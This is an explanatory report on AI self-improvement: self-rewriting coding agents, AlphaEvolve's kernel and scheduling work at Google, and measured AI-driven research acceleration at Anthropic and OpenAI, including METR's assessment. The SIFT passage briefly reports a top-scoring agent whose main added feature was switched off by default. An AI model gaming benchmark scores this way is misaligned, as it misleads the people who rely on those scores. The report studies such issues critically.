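|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.15 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.66 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.90 |

ELITE nearly matched the other two systems on the tasks the systems had practised on, and did better on the two benchmarks that none of them had used. It was 8.8 times as fast as the Darwin Gödel Machine and 3.2 times as fast as the Huxley-Gödel Machine, though these ratios depend partly on how many jobs each system ran at once. The number of tokens (pieces of words) processed is a fairer comparison, and it shows a larger advantage for ELITE, which used about 80 million, compared with 2,900 million for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 2,100 million for the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

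With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE fell further behind on SWE-bench Pro, scoring 45.6% against 50.0% and 48.3%, but it again did best on the other two benchmarks. The older systems had only one run each with this model.

### What still did the judging

ELITE has evaluators, although the paper's title calls the method "evaluation-free". Scripts check whether a version is valid, and a language model judges which changes are worth keeping.

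Without the scripts, ELITE's final agents averaged 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro, 51.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 45.3% on Polyglot, worse than the starting agent on all three. Like STOP, ELITE has no archive to fall back on after a bad change. The scripts can prevent such a change without rejecting many agents. In one run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, the scripts rejected seven of 48 children, six of them by mistake, and two of seven combined versions.

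The scripts can't determine whether a valid change is useful, so that judgment depends on the model's reading of the code. Reading the code worked well here partly because the starting agent had obvious shortcomings, including a crude file editor like the Darwin Gödel Machine's first one.

Task scores are still useful for doing well on a particular benchmark. In a single run, Ren and colleagues tested the seven children on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks each round and kept the best one instead of combining them. The final agent scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, higher than ELITE, but only 62.0% on Polyglot.

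*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) measured more directly how well a model can judge an agent by its code. Its system, SIFT, has a judge model compare pairs of agents without seeing any tasks or results, then turns the judge's preferences into a ranking. For 50 agents, the correlation between this ranking and the ranking by Polyglot score was 0.68 when the judge saw the complete code, but only 0.40 when it saw the starting code and a list of changes.

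The judge also picked a better agent than a short test did. On TerminalBench, a set of long tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, the starting agent solved 14 of 50 tasks, the top scorer 19 and the judge's top choice 18. The researchers then ran all three agents three times on the full 89 tasks. The top scorer averaged 25.0, slightly worse than the starting agent's 26.0, while the judge's top choice averaged 32.7. The top scorer's main addition, a tool for checking its own answers, was switched off by default, and the judge had commented that it "likely does nothing on default runs".

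SIFT still uses benchmark scores alongside the judge, and the judge in this experiment was a stronger model than the one solving the tasks, so Fu and colleagues don't call SIFT pure self-judgement.

### Separating the solver from the improver

None of these experiments directly measures whether an agent has become better at improving agents. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does so by building each system, or hyperagent, from two parts, a task agent that solves problems and a meta agent that rewrites both the task agent and itself. A hyperagent can also change the procedure that writes the requests for improvements, which was fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

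To measure a meta agent's skill, the researchers freeze it, let it produce up to 50 new task agents, and record how much better the best one is than the original. They first let hyperagents develop on two jobs: predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, and writing the reward rules that teach a simulated robot to walk. Then they moved them to a new job, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems:

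| What they moved to the new job | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (both parts untrained) | 0 points |
| Only the task agent | 10 points |
| Only the meta agent | 62 points |
| Both parts | 63 points |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. Among other things, it had added a record of past scores and a memory for lessons. According to one note, the previous change had overcorrected, and the task agent now accepted 94% of papers.

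The researchers also adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine to the first two jobs by hand. Its agents reached 59% accuracy at predicting paper decisions, but their median gain was zero when they moved to maths grading. This is strong evidence that, outside programming, an agent can be good at a task without being good at making improvements. However, the 63-point gain overstates the meta agent's ability. The original task agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from correcting the format.

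The advantage also shrank with time. When the researchers let the hyperagents keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds of maths grading, the experienced ones reached 64% and the new ones 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. Experience helped early on, but it isn't clear that it raised the final score. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

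In programming, where solving tasks and editing an agent require similar skills, making the improvement procedure editable made little difference. Hyperagents' score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the original Darwin Gödel Machine's.

An agent's success at improving itself also depends on the information it gets. The Darwin and Huxley systems base each change on one failed task. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent compares two of its own attempts at different tasks, or its attempt at a task with another agent's attempt at the same one. Starting from 50.8% on about 60 Polyglot tasks, this system reached 93.2%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% with the same number of tests and edits. Removing either type of comparison lowered the score by more than 13 points. These are single runs, but the difference is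 large.

### A new benchmark or a new model

Improvements don't reliably carry over to new benchmarks. In ELITE's comparison, the Darwin and Huxley systems gained more than 26 points on the tasks used to guide their improvement and almost nothing on other tasks. When Liu and colleagues moved agents from Polyglot to SWE-bench Pro, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent scored 13.3%, below the starting agent's 16.7%, while their own agent scored 26.7%.

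Wang and colleagues had better results with a longer search, which used 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4% with GPT-5 mini. The resulting agent then solved 40.1% of 207 unseen tasks from SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the original benchmark. The starting agent solved 34.8%, and SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people, solved 39.6% with the same model. The researchers call their agent's design "human-level", which fits its lead over SWE-agent of about one task.

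Improvements carry over to a new model more easily. Liu and colleagues developed agents on SWE-bench Verified with a small Qwen model, then replaced it with the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With Qwen, the starting agent scored 68.3%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent 73.3% and Liu and colleagues' agent 78.3%. With DeepSeek, the scores were 45.0%, 70.0% and 75.0%, so the gains over the starting agent were larger. The starting agent's low score with DeepSeek suggests that its scaffold suited that model badly, so there was more to fix.

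### Do the gains level off?

In the ELITE run that Ren and colleagues traced in detail, the first accepted update raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 81.7%. The other four added only five points in total, and the score fell twice along the way. Eight of the 60 tasks were still unsolved at the end. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the full benchmark is broken, so some of those eight may be unsolvable. The slowdown could therefore come from the benchmark as well as the method.

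Agents that start out strong also have less room to improve. When Zhang and colleagues started a hyperagent with a human-designed maths grader, its accuracy on the full grading benchmark rose only from 56.1% to 60.1%. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists "agent framework saturation" as a critical negative result for SICA, which had made little progress on problems its model could already reason about well.

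But an agent with a strong model can still improve. Ren and colleagues also ran ELITE on mini-swe-agent, an established coding agent, with Claude Opus 5.5. Over ten rounds, its score on the SWE-bench Pro tasks rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after the first accepted update, 80.0% after the third and 83.3% after the sixth and last. The agent also gained eight points on SWE-bench Verified and six on Polyglot.

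## AlphaEvolve: AI-written code inside the system that trains the next model

ELITE and the Gödel machines rewrite the scaffold around a model. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on whatever program people give it. One of those programs was part of a routine Google uses to train Gemini, the family of models AlphaEvolve runs on.

### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

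Training a language model requires a huge number of matrix multiplications, which combine large grids of numbers. The grids don't fit into a chip's small, fast memory, so the routine that multiplies them, called a kernel, cuts them into tiles and works through the tiles in turn. The tiles must be small enough to fit, but if they are too small, the chip spends its time moving data. The best size depends on the shape of the grids and on the chip. Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing it.

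As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain, people have to supply a working program, such as the engineers' rule, and mark the parts that the system may change. They must also write a scoring function, which runs a candidate program and returns one or more numbers. For the tiling rule, the score depended on how long the kernel took on real chips. The system then repeats five steps:

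1. It draws a parent program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt and asks a Gemini model for an improvement.
3. The model replies with passages to find in the parent and new text to replace them, much like the editing command that the Darwin Gödel Machine added to itself.
4. The system applies the edit, runs the new program and scores it. Candidates take cheap tests first, and only the promising ones go on to expensive tests.
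5. Promising programs go into the database, where they can become parents.

The 2025 version used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many ideas quickly, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed a better one. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, the database deliberately keeps a variety of programs. AlphaEvolve did clearly worse when the researchers gave the model the same starting program every time instead of letting it build on earlier results.

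Google DeepMind had already used this kind of loop in FunSearch. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applied FunSearch to the cap set problem, which is to pick as many points as possible from a grid without any three lying on a line. FunSearch evolved only the function that ranks the points, while a fixed program added them in that order and skipped any that broke the rule. In eight dimensions, it found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before.

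FunSearch could change a single Python function of up to 20 lines, and its results took about a million attempts. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of attempts, which makes it practical to spend about 100 computer-hours testing each one. Larger models didn't improve FunSearch, but AlphaEvolve does better with better models. This matters for self-improvement because improving Gemini also improves AlphaEvolve.

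Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve doesn't edit its own code, and a better tiling rule doesn't help it write the next one. Its prompts are the one partial exception. The model can suggest instructions for itself, which the system evolves in a separate database. When the researchers switched this off, results on one mathematical task got worse.

### Multiplying 4×4 matrices in 48 steps

That task was to find ways of multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications of individual numbers. The standard method needs 64 for two 4×4 matrices. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks, so using his method on the whole matrix and again to multiply the blocks takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

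AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers, which include the ordinary real numbers. Other methods with fewer than 49 existed, but unlike this one, they didn't work when applied repeatedly to larger matrices. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, repeating the new method five times takes about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

AlphaEvolve found the method indirectly, by improving a program that searches for such methods. It started with a standard search program, and 15 successive edits made the program much better at searching. The scoring function ran each version from several random starting points and recorded the lowest number of multiplications it reached. This scoring function is unusually good because anyone can multiply out the resulting formula and confirm that it is exactly right.

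The discovery is separate from AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini's training, though the two are easy to confuse because both involved matrix multiplication. The new tiling rule used in training only changes how the kernel divides the matrices, not the mathematics it performs.

### Changes to Google's data centres, training and chips

An early version of AlphaEvolve worked on Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while half its processors are idle, and the idle half is then wasted. AlphaEvolve's formula for ranking the machines is short enough to work through by hand:

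score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here *c* is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 8 cores and 16 gigabytes free, *c* and *m* are both 0.5, so the score is −3. On a machine with 8 cores and 80 gigabytes free, *c* is 0.5 and *m* is 0.1, so the score is −5.8. Borg would choose the first machine because its score is higher. The job would leave the second machine with 72 gigabytes of free memory but only 4 free cores to use it.

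The researchers scored candidate formulas in a simulator, using past records from the data centres, and tested the winner on recent records the search had not used. After Google adopted the formula everywhere, it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. The formula only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so even a bad formula, though it could have wasted capacity, could not have sent a job to a machine too small for it.

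The tiling rule was similarly safe to experiment with, since a bad rule would make the kernel slow but not wrong. The researchers collected matrix shapes that people at Google used, gave AlphaEvolve half of them to work on, and kept the rest for testing. With the new rule, the kernel was on average 23% faster than with the engineers' rule, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. The search took days. Novikov and colleagues compare this with several months of engineering work, though Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), puts the engineering work at weeks.

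AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit in a Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's AI chip, by removing unnecessary bits. The chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. But the design software Google uses at a later stage found the same simplification independently, so the chip would probably have had it anyway.

### How much one faster routine can save

The two training figures show roughly how much of Gemini's training time the kernel took. If a routine becomes 1.23 times as fast, it needs 1/1.23 of its former time, or about 81%, so it saves about 19%. The saving in total training time is

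total saving = share of training time × (1 − 1/1.23)

With a total saving of 0.01, the kernel's share of the training time comes to 0.01/0.187, or about 5.3%. Even an infinitely fast kernel could therefore have saved no more than that. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a 1967 rule that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by that part's share of the total time.

The 5.3% is an estimate. If "23% faster" means that the kernel's running time fell by 23%, the kernel's share was about 4.3%. The 1% saving is also rounded. If the true saving was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the share was between about 3% and 8%, which is still small.

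Each further improvement of the same size would save less, because the kernel would already take less time. A second would save 0.8% of the original training time and a third 0.7%, and ten in total would save 4.7%. Large savings therefore require work on many parts of the training process.

Some newer systems use this rule to choose what to work on. *AutoKernel* (2026) describes an agent that uses Amdahl's law to decide which of a model's kernels deserve the most effort. The agent moves on once a kernel runs twice as fast as before or reaches 90% of the chip's peak speed, or after two hours or five failed attempts in a row.

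### A closed loop with people in it

The tiling rule completes a loop, because a Gemini model wrote it, Google now uses it to train later Gemini models, and AlphaEvolve can run on those models. In terms of the four questions, this loop changes the training infrastructure.

People set up both evaluators, a timer on real chips for the kernel and a simulator for Borg. They also chose the kernel as a target, supplied the starting rule and decided to adopt the result. Choosing a good target requires knowing which parts of training take the most time, because a 23% gain on a kernel that took 0.1% of the training time would have barely shortened training.

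Writing the scoring function can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months refining their goals and scoring because running the experiments revealed constraints they had not thought of. The mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve set records in 2025 and advised on how to formulate them.

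It is harder to say whether the improved system is better at making the next improvement. A 1% saving means that a 100-day training run finishes a day earlier. The finished model is no better at writing kernels unless Google uses the extra day to train it further, and even then the difference would be very small compared with everything else that changes between two generations of Gemini. There is some recursion through this route, but it is extremely weak.

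The feedback loop is also slow. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say they take "on the order of months" to help the next version of AlphaEvolve. The Darwin Gödel Machine could use a better editing tool in its next iteration, but a faster kernel helps AlphaEvolve only after a new model has been trained. In the May 2025 paper, the researchers were still only planning a more direct route, which was to train the next Gemini on what AlphaEvolve finds so that the model itself gets better at such problems.

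In 2025, most of this work was assisted engineering. AlphaEvolve replaced weeks or months of an engineer's trial and error, but engineers still chose which problems to use it on.

### Results from 2026

Google DeepMind says in *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year after the launch, that it now regularly uses AlphaEvolve in designing its next generation of TPUs. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describes one circuit as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the chips. The circuit would be a more valuable contribution than the bits removed in 2025, but the update doesn't give the size of the saving. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast temporary storage, a job that had previously taken people months.

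Google offered AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025 and to all of them in July 2026, according to an announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) that was later updated with a note. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. By the arithmetic above, this is possible only if the changes affected at least half of the training time, so Klarna probably had much more room for improvement than Google had with Gemini. This example comes from Google's marketing, and Google has no reason to include customers who gained nothing.

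The loop doesn't depend on Google's software or models. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve among the open-source systems that followed. Another open-source system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's results on five of nine problems, though this comparison is less direct because it relies on figures from Google's paper. CodeEvolve also beat both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems when all three had the same budget.

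Work on kernels has advanced beyond the 23% speedup of 2025. At Meta, *KernelEvolve* (2025) made production workloads 1.5 to 2 times as fast and cut development from weeks to hours. In one case it merged two steps of a calculation so that the data could stay in fast memory. An expert might have had the same idea, but the system automates the long trial and error needed to find the exact tile sizes that make it worthwhile. *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's MaxKernel agents made eight production kernels 2.32 times as fast on average as the human-written versions. On a set of 50 test tasks, the figure was 1.58.

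Even a speedup of 2.32 times, far larger than 23%, would save only about 3% of total training time if the kernel takes 5.3% of it. The chip also limits how fast each kernel can run. The gains can continue for a long time only if the loop keeps finding new parts to improve.

Those parts may be harder to score. *ForgeTrain* (2026), which uses AI to build complete training frameworks, points out that one can test a kernel separately for speed and correctness, but a fault in a framework may show up only over an entire training run. An evaluator that has to train a model to judge each candidate is far slower and more expensive than one that only has to time a kernel.

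Google DeepMind's update lists many more uses for AlphaEvolve than the 2025 paper, but it doesn't compare successive versions on the same task, which would show whether improvements are getting easier to find. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, a short news report from 30 November 2026, says the company has since made a stronger claim, attributing a breakthrough in Gemini to recursive self-improvement. It also says that AI agents now control part of the computing resources for developing the next generations. If so, the agents have taken over some of the decisions that people made for AlphaEvolve in 2025. To pass the strict test for recursion, they would also have to improve Gemini more than a frozen set of older agents could with the same resources.

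## AI-written code at Anthropic and OpenAI

AlphaEvolve sped up one routine in Gemini's training, whereas coding agents at Anthropic and OpenAI now help with much of the work of building the next model, from writing training code to monitoring experiments. Both companies have published figures, but most measure activity, such as lines of code or hours of agent use, rather than how much faster the models are improving, which is harder to measure.

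### Claude Code and the code Claude writes

Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025, the same month that Karpathy named vibe coding. Until then, Claude had written only a few percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. By May 2026 the share was more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June. The company's leaders have cited 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

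The share of lines that Claude wrote doesn't show how much time it saved or who made the decisions. If an engineer plans a change in detail and rejects two drafts, the final lines still count as Claude's. By Amdahl's law, Claude can't save more time than engineers used to spend typing code.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when agents began working for longer without help. This timing is good evidence that AI caused the increase.

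The eightfold figure is poor evidence of an equal gain in productivity, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the true gain. The developers in METR's first trial also wrote more code with AI, but they took longer to finish their tasks.

The two figures also seem inconsistent. If each engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times the 2024 amount, but engineers are unlikely to be typing more than before. Anthropic says its records miss some of Claude's code, and that the remainder includes files that other software generates automatically. The true share is therefore probably well above 80%.

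Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agree. A separate Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on its past code, it caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on claude.ai. People also review the code, and this has become a bottleneck because agents write code faster than anyone can read it.

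### How much faster do Anthropic's staff think they are?

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, with what they would have produced without any AI model. They counted only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median estimate was about four times as much output with the model.

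Limiting the question to such projects was sensible, because AI also leads people to take on work they would otherwise have left undone. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic would hardly have assigned anyone to the job for that long, so counting the four years as time saved would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

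The poll's main weakness is that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up, as METR's first trial showed. Anthropic cites METR's research and expects the true figure in March was somewhat below four.

METR had already criticized an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR's review of the report (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that view on other evidence.

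Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, considers a true fourfold gain in productivity very unlikely. Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if the gain were real, Anthropic should be indifferent between keeping AI and giving it up entirely in exchange for having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Some respondents may have been thinking mostly of coding, where AI helps most, and not of their whole job.

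Anthropic also measures how often Claude Code succeeds at the tasks its staff give it. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, reaching 76% in May 2026. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible. This took two hours instead of an estimated two to three days.

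Another copy of Claude determines these success rates by reading each session and counting it as a success if the agent clearly did the job without needing correction. This method misses any fault that neither the user nor that copy of Claude noticed. The rate can also change because people bring different problems to a better model.

### A speed test with a fixed goal

Anthropic avoids the problem of changing tasks by giving every new model the same task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again.

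In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

This is the cleanest of Anthropic's measurements because the task stays the same and the score is based on running time. But the speedup multiples are easy to misread. If the original program took 52 minutes, Opus 4's version would take about 17 minutes and Mythos Preview's would take one. Opus 4 had already removed two thirds of the running time, and Mythos Preview removed most of the rest.

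The result also depends on how slow the starting code was. AlphaEvolve gained 23% on a rule that Google's engineers had already worked on. Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a speedup of real training, and recommends comparing the models with one another and with the human researcher instead. In less than a year, by that comparison, models went from slightly worse than a person given half a day or more to far better.

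### Choosing what to try next

In the speed test, people set the goal. Anthropic also tested how well Claude judges what to do next, using Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Anthropic then showed different Claude models the session up to that moment and asked them to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, decided whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

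Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

This doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, and the judge could see that, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time.

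The two results together give a rough idea of what would happen if a model made every decision. Suppose one in ten of a researcher's decisions is a detour. The model would then have the better idea in

0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20% = 24%

of all cases. It would come out ahead overall only if more than two thirds of the researcher's decisions were detours. A researcher who can ignore bad suggestions might still find the good ones valuable. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, since both models faced the same moments and the same kind of judge. It amounts to about 17 moments out of 129.

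In another experiment, published in April 2026, Claude agents ran a whole research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The floor for performance is how well the weak model does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half of the gap.

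Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which shared their findings with one another, recovered 97%. They worked for a combined 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in a normal week, and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. They designed all the experiments themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. As in AlphaEvolve's work, the agents could measure their progress against a fixed score, which most research questions lack.

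### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of these measurements shows how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. METR investigated that question from 12 August to 29 October 2026, at the company's invitation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed some 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark results, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and AI use. The data covered models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR did not ask to try those models itself, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

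METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Evidence of fast progress could help such a sale. But METR had no obvious wish to find it. Its 2025 trial is the best-known evidence that AI can slow programmers down, and Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team hadn't expected substantial acceleration.

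The public part of METR's case rests on the Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark is useless for measuring progress over several years, because early models fail nearly all of its tasks and later ones solve nearly all of them. A combined index can use easy benchmarks for the old models and hard ones for the new. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen between March 2024 and October 2025:

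| Analysis | Rate of progress, compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. The real uncertainty is wider than the interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which Brinsa explains covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on an assumed distribution of task difficulty, and most of the alternatives METR tried fit the data about equally well. At the low end of this wider uncertainty, progress has hardly sped up.

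METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. In that case, 1.4 may be the more accurate estimate. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Mowshowitz points out that, from the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise kept the same pace. The later unreleased models continue the steeper trend, which makes a lasting change more likely. But progress at Anthropic was rather slow for a while before October 2025, so the comparison may overstate how much it sped up afterward.

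METR based its overall judgement partly on evidence that it could not publish, and not everyone on the team agreed with that judgement. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks can score.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress were 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would add about 0.7 to the rate and everything else about 0.2, so without AI the company would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

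Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but is much less sure about the 80%. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff disagree about the cause. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them.

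In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. METR treats the result as very loose evidence. Still, a twelvefold speedup for researchers may be consistent with a twofold speedup in the models. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why the speedup for researchers should be much larger. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

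Better models come from more training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows at its usual rate, any speedup in progress has to come from algorithms. Suppose algorithms normally account for half of all progress. To double the total rate, their contribution must triple, from 0.5 to 1.5. If they normally account for two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, partly because AI may not be responsible for all of the acceleration.

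Finding better algorithms in turn requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight,

speed of finding algorithms = √(labour × experiment compute)

If compute for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the speed takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Cotra adds an allowance for new ideas taking more work as the easiest ones are used up, and arrives at a speedup of perhaps ten times for the researchers. Cotra acknowledges that this is a guess with a wide margin of error.

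The result depends heavily on weighting labour and experiments equally. If labour counted for 70% and experiments for 30%, the range before the final adjustment would be 2.7 to 4.8 times instead of four to nine. The agreement between Cotra's ten and the staff's 12 is therefore less impressive than it looks, since one figure depends on an assumed formula and the other on emoji. Even so, when researchers have to wait for experiments, making the researchers twice as fast will not double the rate of progress.

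METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Researchers told METR they saw "signs of life", which suggested such contributions could come soon.

### What Anthropic withheld

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states in its opening note that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists the main gaps as intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

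METR could say where a removal affected its conclusions, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they can't check the 80% estimate, because Anthropic removed the reasons for it. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic quoted by Brinsa, accepted that the removals made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. He also wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but it was "hard to say exactly how much".

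Two other details are relevant to METR's independence. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic also offered a job to a member of the METR team, who declined it. A colleague without such a conflict reviewed that member's work.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup, so small differences around two matter. According to Cotra, the company reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026, Anthropic said in the public version of a document that the speedup was not yet a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR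 calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has passed the point of twofold acceleration. The company wrote in the documents for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" that level. Estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it has reached twofold, and a threshold that depends on such a measurement is hard to enforce.

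### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI has published two reports on its own research. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

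By mid-August, the median member of the research organisation used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. These figures measure how much AI the staff used, not what they got from it, so a day an agent spends on a bad idea counts as much as a day on a good one.

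The number of experiments per active experimenter was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. It rose along with the use of coding agents, but OpenAI had also acquired much more computing power, which would have allowed more experiments even without the agents.

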